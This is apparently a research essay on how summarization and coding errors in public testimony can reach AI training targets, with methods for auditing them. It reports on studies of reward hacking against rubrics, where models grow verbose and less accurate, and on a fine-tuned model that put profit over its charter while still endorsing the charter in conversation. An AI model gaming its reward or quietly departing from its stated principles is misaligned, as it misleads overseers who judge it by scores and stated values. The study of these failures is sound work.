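The team averaged people's rankings into one crowd ranking per prompt, then checked how often CoVal's scores put pairs of answers in the same order. Random scores would match on half the pairs. CoVal-full matched on 75% and CoVal-core on 76%, and the two versions agreed with each other on about 90%. The team concludes that the condensed rubrics preserve most of the signal in the full ones.

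This is good evidence that condensing preserved common preferences. If it had removed something most people cared about, CoVal-core should have done worse. But the test cannot show whether minority criteria survived, because losing one can leave the score unchanged or even improve it.

Suppose 16 people want an answer about medicines to get straight to the point, and the carer wants it to check first whether the user is a teenager. As in the table, the two criteria contribute 8 and 10. Answer X meets only the first criterion, and answer Y only the second. CoVal-full would give X a score of 8/18, or 0.44, and Y a score of 10/18, or 0.56. But the crowd prefers X by 16 to 1, so this pair counts as a mistake for CoVal-full. If the condensing step drops the carer's criterion, X wins and CoVal-core gets the pair right, so removing her view counts as an improvement on this measure.

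The choice of answers made minority losses still harder to detect. All three answers to each prompt were derived from the one the crowd already preferred, so the test excluded any different answer that a minority had liked in the original study. Removing a criterion could also change the order of the answers only if they differed on that criterion. For example, if none of the three answers about polygyny mentioned Islam, dropping the request for Islamic context could not affect their order.

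The team had generated the original answers to represent different points of view, so they were more varied. On those answers, the match with the crowd was 61% for CoVal-full and 58% for CoVal-core. CoVal-full's small advantage could mean that condensing loses more when answers express different viewpoints, but it could also be noise. Hitzig and colleagues caution against comparing the two studies' scores directly, since the answers differed in several ways.

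The 90% agreement between the versions has the same limitation, because it measures only whether they put answers in the same order. On 420 pairs, they would disagree on about 42. Those would be the most useful pairs to inspect, but the average does not show what they had in common. The three percentages together also suggest that both versions contradicted the crowd on about 20% of pairs, and these shared mistakes count as agreement.

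CoVal scores match individuals' preferences much less well than the crowd's. A given person preferred the higher-scoring answer only a little over 60% of the time. Some of this gap is inevitable, because if 65% of people prefer one answer, a score that ranks it first matches the crowd but contradicts 35% of individuals. For fidelity, it matters whether the people the score contradicts are disproportionately those whose criteria the condensing step removed. Researchers could test this by comparing people whose criteria survived with people whose criteria did not, since the returning participants saw prompts they had rated before.

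### What CoVal is for

Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They say about 1,000 people and 1,000 invented prompts cannot support strong claims about what people in general want, and that the criteria they supplied may have influenced what participants wrote. Models decided which criteria were unclear, redundant or conflicting, and those decisions may reflect the models' quirks. The team reviewed some of the models' work and released CoVal-full so others could check it, but also calls for more transparent methods and for tests of how much the results depend on such choices.

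The CoVal paper presents CoVal mainly as a tool for research and diagnosis, including audits and controlled training experiments. It does not say that OpenAI trained a released model on CoVal. The paper's demonstration uses CoVal to compare five models from the GPT-5 family. All scored above 50%, and the reasoning models did better than the chat models.

A rubric lets readers check the reasons for a score. In one example, a parent asks for help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. The CoVal-core criteria include avoiding personal opinions and affirming that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. These criteria are at least in tension, although the selection was supposed to remove conflicts. GPT-5's chat version got full marks for both. Its printed reply encourages kindness and leaves a blank for the family's belief, but never affirms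 equal legitimacy, so the second mark looks like a mistake.

When a rubric is published, readers can catch errors like this, remove any criterion they consider inappropriate, and recalculate the scores. Hitzig and colleagues warn against treating a CoVal score as a general measure of quality. A model trained to maximize it could learn to produce long, checklist-like answers that satisfy each criterion superficially, and any bias in the criteria could become stronger.

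## How a summarization error reaches the trained model

For a mistake in a summary to change a model's behavior, the training target has to repeat the mistake, training on that part of the target has to affect the model, and the effect has to show up in what the model does. Researchers have measured how often summaries contain mistakes and have shown that faulty targets change what models do, but mostly in separate experiments. The link between the two, that targets inherit mistakes from summaries, is largely an inference, though a fairly safe one, because someone who writes rules from a summary alone has no other source for what people said.

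No published study seems to have traced a known summarization error through to the trained model. Huang and colleagues came closest when they trained a model on the public's principles, but they compared it with a model whose constitution differed throughout, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of an error in one principle.

When a language model summarizes testimony, a common mistake is to add something the person didn't say. *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026) had four language models rewrite contributions to citizen consultations in clearer language, then examined 100 rewrites that annotators had corrected. Of the errors, 72% were analysis or conclusions that the model had added, although the prompt told it not to add anything. A model rewriting the carer's answer might add that she wants her son treated differently because medical information upsets teenagers. Her actual reason was that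 he would "just do whatever it said". A developer who believed the invented reason might train the model to speak gently to teenagers, when the carer wanted it to be careful about what it told them to do.

### Thresholds and repeated merging

Suppose a developer collects testimony from 1,000 people and writes a rule only for views that more than 5% of them hold. Sixty people, or 6%, want an exception for teenagers. The coder has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 99.5%, so the share it reports is

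true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity) = 0.06 × 0.60 + 0.94 × 0.005 ≈ 0.041

The coder finds 36 of the 60 people and wrongly adds about five others, so it reports 4.1%. That is below the 5% threshold, so the exception gets no rule, and the views of all 60 people are lost although the coder missed 24 of them. Yet the coder is right about 97% of the full sample, and its kappa is a respectable 0.70. With this coder, a view needs the support of about 7.6% of people to pass a 5% threshold, and a larger sample would not change that.

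Insertions can have the opposite effect. If only 3% of people hold a view, a coder with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97% will also be about 97% accurate, but it will report that 5.6% hold it. More than half of the people it counts will never have expressed the view, and the developer will write a rule for a view that should have missed the threshold.

Repeated merging causes further losses. If a view has an 80% chance of surviving each of three stages, and the stages are independent, its chance of surviving all three is 0.8³, or 51%. Real stages are probably not independent, because a view that is hard to summarize once is likely to be hard to summarize again. Suppose half of all views always survive and the other half, which are harder to summarize, have a 60% chance at each stage. The average chance at the first stage is still 80%, and 61% of all views survive the three stages.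 But only 22% of the harder views do, so the same kinds of view are lost repeatedly. Nobody has measured these survival rates in a real project.

### Wrong preference labels

A single wrong preference label should do little harm, because it competes with thousands of others. Researchers usually test this by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a random share of the training data. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) did so with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains a model to make preferred answers more likely than rejected ones. The table gives the trained models' win rates on two datasets:

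| Labels flipped | Anthropic HH | UFB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 60.3% |
| 20% | 81.8% | 58.3% |
| 30% | 81.5% | 57.0% |
| 40% | 79.6% | 55.5% |

Even with 40% of the labels wrong, the model lost only about five percentage points. *TLRS-DPO* (2026) reports a larger drop of 8.7% for DPO on another benchmark when 20% of the labels were wrong. Still, random errors mostly weaken a preference without reversing it. If 80% of people prefer answer A to answer B, flipping a fifth of the labels at random still leaves 68% of them favoring A (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

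Consistent errors can do far more damage. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, had a model choose which ship to send on a trading run. They first trained it on 190 million tokens of documents about a charter of rules for such decisions, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximizing profit led to the same choice. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the team replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that put profit first, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time.

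The 164 examples had so much influence because they were the only ones that distinguished the two motives. Exceptions in testimony could easily create the same situation. A direct answer to an adult's question about medicines fits both "be direct with everyone" and "be direct except with teenagers", so only the few examples with teenage users can teach a model the difference. If a judge model labels those examples using a rule that has lost the exception, the wrong labels will fall on the only examples that could have taught it, and no correct labels will offset them.

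The experiment used an invented world and example answers, not preference labels, so the size of the effect may not carry over. The results also suggest that the damage could be hard to notice, because in ordinary conversation the model discussed and endorsed the charter about as often as before, even though it now put profit first.

### Differences that labels do not record

Even accurate labels can lose a minority's view if they leave out the circumstances behind each choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this missing information "hidden context". In their invented example, a company trains a college admissions assistant on feedback from its customers. Most of them have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States pay for college. The assistant therefore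 learns to mention the grant less, which is slightly better for most students and much worse for those who need the money.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in such cases, standard preference learning ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count:

Borda count of an answer = average probability that people prefer it to each alternative

This measures how often people prefer an answer, but not how much they care. Suppose reading about the grant leaves 80% of students one point worse off and the other 20% twenty points better off. The average student gains 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2 points. But if there are only two possible answers, the one without the grant wins 80% of the comparisons, and training favours it.

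They also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, no matter how many there are. Written reasons could supply some of the missing information. For example, a student who writes "I can't go without this" conveys both who is asking and how much the answer matters, but the coder has to keep both parts for that information to be useful.

Their partial remedy is a reward model that estimates a range of scores for each answer instead of one score. A wide range can mean that people judged the answer by different standards. They tested the method on data that mixed ratings of helpfulness with ratings of harmlessness, without recording which was which. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. Judging answers by the low end of their range reduced this to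 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. But this approach mainly protects people who strongly object to an answer. It might not help the students who need to hear about the grant, because the low end of the range for an answer that mentions it would reflect the people who dislike that answer.

### Wrong and missing rubric lines

A rubric line affects every answer scored with it, so there are no correct labels to offset a mistake in that line. *RubricArmor* (2026) points out that if a rubric omits an essential criterion, an answer can violate that criterion without losing reward.

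Training against a flawed target can make a model worse. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct study of this. It trained a small model to answer medical questions, using a fairly reliable judge model to score the answers against rubrics. Three leading models then compared the trained model's answers with those of the original. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they were not.

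On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers rose by 1.07 in completeness but fell by 0.85 in factual correctness and 2.91 in conciseness. They also became less relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues found that about 90% of the weight in such rubrics rewarded answers for containing something, and less than 9% penalized errors or unwanted content. They acknowledge that this correlation does not prove the imbalance caused the decline. The judges that scored answers without rubrics were also models, which could have their own biases.

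*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar decline using physician-written criteria kept out of training. As the model's rubric score rose, its score on the physicians' criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever," the model wrote about 10,900 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for that case. The paper attributes the decline to adding up scores across criteria, which lets a response offset failures on the most important criteria by meeting minor ones.

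These results are a bad sign for testimony like the carer's, much of which is about what a model should not do. If a summary keeps only "wants direct answers about medicines", training might work against her reservations. Checking a user's age takes up space and delays the answer, so a rubric that rewards only directness would favor responses that skip the check.

A wrongly awarded point can also change the direction of training. Many rubric methods have the model write several answers to the same prompt and calculate an advantage for each:

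advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose four answers meet 3, 3, 2 and 2 of a rubric's four criteria, for rewards of 0.75, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.5. The last answer's reward is below the average of 0.625, so training discourages it. If the judge wrongly credits that answer with one more criterion, its reward rises to 0.75 and the average to 0.69, so training encourages it instead. *MetaRubric* (2026) confirmed that crediting an answer for content it lacks can cause such a reversal.

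Omitting criteria at random is much less dangerous than losing a view in a summary, because a criterion omitted at one training step still shapes training at others, while the lost view is missing from every step. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removed a new random selection of about 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step to make it harder for a model to exploit any one of them.

Poor rubrics also make reward models less accurate. In *C2* (2026), raising the share of low-quality rubrics from 10% to 90% cut one reward model's accuracy from 73% to 52%, about the same as guessing between two answers. The accuracy of a version that could reject misleading rubrics fell only from 76% to 70%. But a rubric that omits one minority's exception may look good, so a model like this may not reject it.

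*RAR^2* (2026) instead discards criteria on which a judge model's verdicts are unstable, which improved agreement between the reward and experts' assessments. This is a reasonable way to reduce random error, but it could remove a valid exception that is hard to judge, such as one that depends on guessing a user's age. It would also keep a wrong criterion that the judge applied consistently.

### The wording of principles

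*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) recounts that Constitutional AI's developers tested a single broad principle early on, roughly to do what is good for humanity, and the resulting model was fairly well aligned. But more specific principles gave them better control over particular behaviours. A reservation like the carer's concerns a particular behaviour, so a summary that makes it vaguer could remove most of its effect.

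*Domain-Specific Constitutional AI* (2025) tested how vaguer principles affect a mental health chatbot. The team fine-tuned one model on four specific principles and another on a version in which two of the four were vaguer. For example, "Ensure access to critical resources" replaced an instruction to include crisis resources such as a suicide helpline. The total score was 24.08 with the specific principles, 18.29 with the vaguer ones and 13.74 with none. The scoring guidelines may have overlapped with the specific principles, which would exaggerate the difference.

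The reason given for a rule can affect the trained model as much as the rule itself. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) trained two copies of a model on documents about different specifications, then fine-tuned both on the same preferences between cheeses. One specification attributed those preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other to a liking for American things. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred affordable art and transport, while the second took more pro-American political positions.

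An invented reason could plausibly change a trained model's behaviour. The consultation study found that models often add justifications, and the cheese experiment found that a justification can determine what a model does in new situations, but nobody has tested the two steps together. If the specification explained the carer's exception by saying that medical information upsets teenagers, a model might also avoid telling a 15-year-old what a diagnosis means. If it gave her real reason instead, the model might explain the diagnosis freely but take care over doses.

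People's real reasons also help a model apply their wishes to new cases. The team compared specifications for reducing harmful actions by AI agents. The rate at which one model twisted its own safety policies to justify harm fell from 20% to 2% when explanations were added to the rules, but only to 12% when more detailed rules of the same total length were added instead. A summarizer that keeps people's wishes and discards their reasons may therefore remove the part that would help a model most with new cases.

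Even if the principle is correct, the model may not follow it. Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's seven clauses out of the fine-tuning examples. The larger of their two models followed those clauses 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model never given the charter. The smaller one improved from 26% to 37%. So if the carer's exception were in the specification but in none of the examples, the model might follow it only about half the time.

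Other evidence suggests that many changes to a constitution make little difference. *MedConstBench* (2026) gave ten models four constitutions and scored their answers to medical ethics questions. Scores for respecting patients' autonomy and for justice changed the most, while scores for doing patients good were already high and hardly changed. A mistake in a principle probably matters less when the principle covers something the model would do anyway.

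In *EigenBench* (2025), five models each wrote a constitution from the same ten conservative principles, and the researchers used each version to rate the models' behaviour. The ratings varied little between versions, with a standard deviation of at most 16 points on a scale where models often differ by 50 or more. The experiment tested evaluation rather than training. It also compared different wordings of the same content, so it gives little reassurance about a summary that drops a condition.

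Ambiguity causes trouble even in specifications that experts wrote carefully. In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues generated more than 300,000 requests that forced a trade-off between principles. They found thousands of contradictions or ambiguities, and in some of these cases models from the same company made different but defensible choices. If a summary omits the detail that would settle such a case, the model's existing tendencies may determine its response.

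### Reconstructing preferences from principles

One way to estimate how much a short list of principles loses is to try to recover the original choices from it. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, took pairs of answers in which people had chosen one, and had a language model propose principles that would explain each choice. Software grouped similar principles and kept one from each group at random. The model then applied each remaining principle to the data, and the team kept those that best predicted people's choices. Finally, a model that saw only the list tried to reproduce the choices. Formally, the aim is to find

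the list of at most n principles that maximizes agreement between the original and reproduced choices

This procedure could easily lose an exception. "Prefer direct answers" and "prefer direct answers, except for teenagers" would probably fall into the same group, and which one survived would depend on chance. By default, the method also discards any principle relevant to less than 10% of the data, which would remove most rules about teenagers, even ones people felt strongly about.

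The test is also less informative when people want what the model already prefers. On ordinary preferences, a model did about as well without the principles as with them, so Findeis and colleagues reversed everyone's choices. In their larger test, a model without the principles matched 34% of the reversed choices, and one with them matched 61%. The principles had clearly captured some of what people preferred, but the model using them still chose wrongly for more than a third of the pairs. Some of those errors may reflect inconsistent human choices rather than gaps in the principles.

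A follow-up study, *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026), found that the result also depends on how the principles are applied. It compared two methods using the same list. In one, a model read all the principles and chose an answer. In the other, each principle counted as one vote and the majority decided. The two methods agreed on only 73% of pairs, where chance would give about 50%. Refining the principles raised agreement to 78%.

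Different models agreed about 73% of the time on which answer a given principle favoured, while the same model agreed with itself 81% of the time across repeated runs. Even a faithful principle can therefore have different effects depending on which model applies it, so it is hard to attribute a trained model's behaviour to an error in the summary without checking how the judging model applied the principle.

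### One model family at every stage

A developer can use models from one family to interview people, summarize their answers, write the rubric and judge the model in training. Anthropic has already used Claude to conduct and code 80,508 interviews and to create training data from Claude's constitution, but it has not linked any interview to a specific rule.

Later stages may miss the mistakes of earlier ones. Suppose a summarizer drops 20% of the exceptions in the testimony, and a second model that checks the summary also overlooks 20% of them. If the two models' errors are independent, 4% of the exceptions remain lost, but if both models miss the same exceptions, 20% do.

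Using one family could also hide the problem, because a developer could mistake its more consistent results for accuracy.

Switching to another company's model helps only with errors that the two models don't share. All four models in the consultation study tended to add analysis. Mahmoud and colleagues likewise found that their weak judge made about seven times as many scoring mistakes as their strong one, but the mix of mistakes was almost the same. In about a third of cases, the criterion had two requirements and the judge gave credit for meeting only one. A judge that does this could give full marks to a confident guess under the criterion "answers directly and admits doubt".

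*EigenBench* had five models write constitutions and found no apparent bias in the ratings towards the model that had written the one in use. This is some evidence against models favouring their own work, but a judge that favours no model can still share the blind spots of the models it judges.

### Human review, later feedback and other choices

Human review could stop many errors before training. People are good at noticing a rule that looks strange, and expert input also improves rubrics. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) found that models did better when the language models writing the rubrics had expert reference answers to work from. But reviewers who see only the finished rules could easily miss an omission, because they won't know that 60 people asked for an exception for teenagers.

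Feedback after release could also correct a model. The trading experiment suggests that a small amount of consistent data can override a written charter, which is encouraging if the later data are right. But ordinary feedback has the same problem of missing context. If most users like direct answers and the labels don't record users' ages, more feedback could strengthen the behaviour the carer was worried about.

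Choices about sampling and aggregation may well matter more than errors in summaries. In the example with the 5% threshold, the exception would have survived the same inaccurate coding if the developer had set the threshold at 4%. If the people who wanted it had been half as likely as others to take part, they would have made up only 3% of the sample, and the exception would have been dropped even with perfect coding. In the college example, the minority loses even though every label is correct. Condensing CoVal's rubrics also changed few of their rankings, so the average summary error probably has little effect on how a model behaves overall.

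That argument is weaker for exceptions, which affect few answers but can matter a lot to the people concerned. Coding errors can also distort the choices the objection treats as more important. A developer who knew that 6% of people wanted an exception could ask whether a 5% threshold was fair to them. If coding errors lower the reported figure to 4.1%, the developer will probably set the view aside, believing the threshold has worked as intended.

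## How to audit codes, summaries and targets

If 6% of people want an exception and the coder reports 4.1%, the developer can discover the error only by checking the testimony. An audit compares some of the output with the testimony, and different methods catch different errors. Hand-coding a random sample shows whether a count is too high or too low, but will turn up few examples of a rare view. Tracing a rule to its sources can show that nobody asked for it, but not that another rule is missing. The people who testified can sometimes catch changes of meaning that no one else would notice.

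### Correcting a count

Suppose a model codes 10,000 answers and reports that 12% of people want direct medical information from AI. The developer draws 500 answers at random, and people code them without seeing the model's labels. They find the view in 15% of the sample, where the model found it in 11%. The model was four points too low on these answers, so the developer adds four points to its overall figure:

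corrected share = model's share of all answers + (human share of sample − model's share of sample) = 12% + (15% − 11%) = 16%

The result is 16% rather than 15% because the sample happened to contain a slightly smaller share of answers the model marks than the full collection does.

This is the simplest form of prediction-powered inference. As *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) explains, the uncertainty that comes from the hand-coded sample depends on the differences between the human and machine labels. Suppose the two disagreed on 6% of the sample, or 30 answers. The model must then have missed 25 answers that people marked and marked five that they did not. The 95% margin of error is

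1.96 × √((0.06 − 0.04²) / 500) ≈ 0.021

or about two points. The 500 human codes alone would have given 15%, with a margin of about three points. To reach two points without the model, people would have had to code about 1,100 answers.

The corrected figure is right on average even if the model is biased. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) also describes a version that weights the model's labels. With a suitable weight, the estimate is at least as precise as one from human labels alone. In the example, the best weight is about 0.85, which changes the result only from 16% to 15.9%. The weight matters more with a worse model. If people and the model disagreed on more than about 13% of the answers, the unweighted correction would be less precise than using the human labels alone.

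Design-based supervised learning is a related method for codes that go into a further analysis, such as whether parents are more likely than others to want an exception for teenagers. Each hand-coded answer gets an adjusted code:

adjusted code = machine code + (human code − machine code) / chance of being hand-coded

All other answers keep their machine code. In the example, each answer has a 5% chance of being hand-coded, so a hand-coded answer that the model missed gets a code of 0 + 1/0.05 = 20, to stand for itself and 19 others like it. That is an odd value for a yes-or-no code, but the average over all 10,000 answers is again 16%. The formula also lets a developer hand-code more answers from a small group, provided they record each answer's chance of being chosen. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) tested the method on 18 tasks and found little bias.

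These corrections are easy to apply. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* lists ready-made software for them, including the Python package ppi_py. Saving the model's probability for each code also helps, since *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) found that keeping only the final label can affect the efficiency of later analysis.

When Baumann and colleagues used machine labels without correction, either alone or pooled with human labels, they found false differences 30% to 38% of the time instead of the intended 5%. One correction method brought the rate back to about 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But with 1,000 human labels, they got the best balance between false and missed differences by using only those labels. A developer who only wants to compare common views might therefore do better to hand-code 1,000 answers and not use machine labels.

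Correction helps much less with rare views. If 1% of people hold a view, a sample of 500 should contain about five of them. If the human coders and the model disagree on three answers, the margin of error would be about 0.7 percentage points, nearly as large as the 1% being measured. A single overall correction also doesn't remove differences between groups of speakers, so the developer has to correct each group separately. With 100 hand-coded answers from a group and the same 6% disagreement, the margin grows to almost five points.

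The correction also assumes the human codes are correct. Suppose 90 people in the sample (18%) expressed the view, but the coders missed 15 of them because they had agreed on too narrow a rule. The corrected figure should be 19%, but the developer gets 16%, with a range of about 14% to 18% that excludes the correct figure. Coding more answers by the same rule would only narrow the range around the wrong figure. Two independent coders will catch each other's slips, but not a misreading they share. If they disagree because the answers are ambiguous, the developer can calculate the corrected figure with each coder's codes and report both.

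How people choose the reference answers matters too. Imbue's *Methodology for analyzing the individual comments to the NTIA’s AI RFC* describes the AI company's audit of GPT-4, which answered 15 yes-or-no questions about each of 1,198 public comments to a US government agency. The team checked GPT-4's answers against its own careful labels for 18 hand-picked comments and against labels from 406 online participants. Both GPT-4 and the participants reported concerns that were absent more often than they missed concerns that were present.

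A hand-picked set like this is good for finding faults in a prompt, but it can't be used to correct a percentage because it is not a random sample. Imbue's quality checks probably also raised the agreement. The team excluded participants whose answers differed too much from the reference labels or from other participants' answers, and it rewrote or dropped questions until people agreed on them. This produces clean data, but a question like "Does this person want a different rule for teenagers?" might be rewritten or dropped.

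### Deciding whether a model can replace a coder

A developer may also want to know whether a model codes well enough to replace a person. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) introduced a test for this, in which at least three people label the same 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out one person at a time and compares how well the model and that person agree with the others. A tie counts for both. The model counts as beating a person if it is not worse by more than a set allowance, which reflects how much cheaper the model is. It passes if it beats at least half the people. On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed with some prompt, though all six are now old.

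The basic test can pass a model that never applies a rare code. Suppose three of 100 answers contain the exception for teenagers. Every human coder marks those three, and the model marks no answers. The model ties with the human coders on 97 answers and loses on three. If the allowance is ten percentage points, the model passes without having found any of the exceptions. Calderon and colleagues propose a modified version for unbalanced labels, and a developer looking for exceptions should use it.

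A newer test avoids this problem and works when different people label different items, as crowd workers usually do. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly draws a sample of items with several human labels each, replaces one label per item with the model's, and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. By default, the model passes if the test shows that the replacement increases disagreement by less than 10%. The model that never marks the exception would fail, because with three labels per answer it would lower alpha from 1 to about 0.49.

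About 100 items were often enough for this test. Across 20 datasets, 35% of model-dataset pairs passed with the standard prompt and 47% passed with the best of five prompts, though some of the increase may come from having five attempts. Whether a model passed depended mainly on the task, so a developer can't rely on a result from someone else's project.

Both tests measure whether the model preserves what the human coders have in common, so neither can detect a mistake the model shares with them. Omar and colleagues also warn that a model can pass while disagreeing with a smaller group of annotators, and suggest running the test within each group. For testimony, dividing the answers by who was speaking would be at least as useful.

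When a model's main fault is assigning too many codes, requiring several models to agree can help. Soria tested 16 models from six providers on 3,208 survey answers and assigned a code only if every model in a panel chose it. The false positive rate fell from 50% to 3% on the most ambiguous categories, but categories with clear criteria did not benefit. Three cheap models from different providers were enough to reliably outperform GPT-5. Combining different-sized models from one family did not help, nor did varying the temperature.

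A panel that must be unanimous misses everything that any one of its models misses, so it suits counts of common but vaguely defined concerns. To find exceptions, a developer can instead have a person read every answer that at least one model flags.

### Finding views that are missing

If a share p of people hold a view, the chance that at least one of them appears in a random sample of n answers is

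1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of people hold a view, a reader has a 63% chance of seeing it at least once in 100 answers and a 95% chance in 300. If only one person in a thousand holds it, the chance in 300 answers is 26%. One example may not be enough, because the reader could take it for an oddity. The reader would need about 915 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least five examples of the 1% view.

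Finding rare views therefore requires targeted reading of answers such as those that the models coded differently or could not code, and those far in meaning from the rest. A search for words such as "unless", "except", "son" and "daughter" would be crude but quick, and it would find the carer's answer.

The developer should also read a random sample of the answers that nothing flagged. Suppose a targeted search of 10,000 answers finds 60 people who want an exception, and a random 300 of the remaining answers contain none. As many as about 1% of the remaining people, or nearly 100, could still want one, so the search might have found fewer than half of those who do.

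Sometimes a view disappears because the codebook has no category for it. Anthropic's *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025) describes a way to check for this. The researchers had six categories for emotional conversations with Claude. They had Claude judge separately whether each of 116,015 randomly sampled conversations was emotionally significant, and found that 86% of the significant ones fell into at least one category. They then examined the rest, which often involved subjects they had meant to exclude, such as requests for medical information.

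In a consultation, the broad question could be "Does this person attach any condition to what they want?" If many answers get a yes but have no code for a condition, the codebook needs more codes. This check can fail because the same model assigns the codes and answers the broad question, so it may miss a condition such as "Not my son" both times.

An auditor should also ask whether a view must reach a minimum count to be reported. Anthropic's tool for analysing Claude conversations drops any cluster with fewer than a set number of conversations or accounts, according to an August 2026 appendix. This probably helps to protect privacy, but in a similar tool for testimony, a view below the minimum would be left out even if the model had read it accurately.

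Planted-view tests measure these losses directly. The auditor adds statements with a known meaning to a copy of the testimony, runs the whole process and looks for them after each stage. To test the exception, the auditor could write ten statements phrased as rules ("It should depend on age") and ten phrased as remarks ("My daughter would believe anything it told her"). If nine of the rules but only four of the remarks received the right code, the developer would know that the model more often miscodes speakers who express the exception through remarks. The auditor could also vary the number of planted statements to find out how common a view has to be before the summary mentions it.

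*Clio Privacy Preserving Insights into Real World AI Use* reports that Clio, an Anthropic tool that groups conversations by topic, reconstructed the known topic distribution of a synthetic dataset with 94% accuracy. This is a good result for common topics, but a tool could miss a topic that made up 1% of the data and still score 94%.

Planted statements may be easier to recognize than real testimony because auditors tend to write more clearly than people talk. Statements written by a model may be especially easy for another model to recognize. Adapting real answers from the hand-coded sample would help. The test also covers only the views the auditor plants, so the auditor should read some testimony before choosing them.

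### Checking whether a summary covers people's views

To check coverage, an auditor takes each person's answer and looks for its content in the summary. The auditor then averages the results for each group of speakers and compares them with averages for randomly chosen groups of the same size. This shows whether the summary covers some groups worse than chance would explain. Scoring thousands of answers is hard, and the obvious shortcut is to use a judge model.

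*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* gave ordinary language models the same instructions as the human raters for DeliberationBank, the collection of opinions and rated summaries. The models' scores did not correlate above 0.4 with people's on any of the four qualities. The team's small judge model, trained on human ratings, averaged a correlation of about 0.48, while the next best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged about 0.20.

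Some of this disagreement may come from inconsistency in the people's ratings. Only one person gave each rating, so nobody knows how closely two people with the same opinion would have agreed. The judge models are also from 2025 or earlier. Still, with a correlation of 0.48, the models' ratings account for less than a quarter of the variation in people's ratings, which is too little to tell whether a summary covers a particular person.

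Averaging over many people reduces random error, so a judge could still be useful for comparing summarizers. The trained judge ranked five summarizers in the same order as people did for informativeness. For coverage, the quality that matters most here, its ranking had a correlation of only 0.60 with people's. A random ranking of five models would do at least that well more than one time in six.

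Narrower questions should work better. The judges in DeliberationBank had to predict how well a person would feel the summary reflected their view, which depends partly on what that person cares about. Whether a summary mentions an exception for teenagers is closer to a matter of fact. Imbue's team similarly switched from five-point scales to yes-or-no questions for coding because the models' answers on the scales were unreliable. It also tried having models summarize the comments, but found that the summaries often hid important content.

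An auditor can therefore divide each answer into separate points and check for them one at a time. The carer's answer would become three questions, about directness, admitting doubt and her son. People should do the final check on exceptions, at least until someone has shown that a judge model answers these questions correctly.

### Tracing a rule to its sources

Tracing each clause of a summary or target back to the statements behind it is a better way to find insertions than a coverage check, which works from the testimony to the summary.

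Auditing is easiest if the developer keeps records from the start. QualAnalyzer, the coding tool that Lu and colleagues built, stores the prompt, the input and the model's output for every segment of text. In their interview study, it also kept the passages the model quoted to support each code. When the model counted more mentions than the original researcher, anyone could have read the quotations to see which count was better. But a quotation shows only that the model found some support for a code, and the codes it failed to apply have no quotations to check.

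A clause in a merged summary is harder to trace because it may draw on hundreds of statements. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) proposes using software that splits the summary into clauses and scores how similar each one is to every contribution. The software then removes the likely sources, has the model write the clause again and measures how much it changes. For each clause, it lists the probable sources with a confidence score. Participants could use this list to see what their contribution had influenced, or why a clause was there.

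An auditor can remove sources to find rules that came from the model rather than the testimony. Suppose a draft contains the clause "Take more care with teenagers" and cites the 11 people who asked for it. The auditor regenerates the draft 20 times with their statements and 20 times without. If the clause appears in 18 of the drafts with the statements and two of those without, it probably depends on what the people said. If it appears in 17 of the drafts without the statements, the model would have written it anyway. The auditor needs repeated drafts because a model's wording varies from run to run, and has to remove all 11 statements together because removing only one would probably change nothing.

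The similarity scores are less convincing. Zaghouani suggests flagging a group of participants as under-represented if no clause has a similarity above 0.7 to any of their contributions. In an invented example about city transport, 12 of 200 participants want better access for disabled people. The draft mentions "inclusive design" but scores only 0.52 for this group, and one member objects that the draft leaves out wheelchair-accessible vehicles. Real scores may not separate good clauses from bad ones this clearly. "Give everyone direct answers about medicines" and "Give everyone except teenagers direct answers about medicines" differ by two words and could easily score above 0.7. Zaghouani accepts that developers would need to calibrate the threshold against human judgments.

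Nobody has yet shown that the whole procedure works, since the paper presents a design without results. It estimates that the removal tests would take 15 minutes for 500 participants and 18 hours for 50,000, and would make tracing 50% to 60% more expensive. Zaghouani also recommends that human raters, rather than judge models, decide whether a summary represents people fairly. Detailed tracing also reduces privacy, and people may speak less freely if others can trace a clause back to them.

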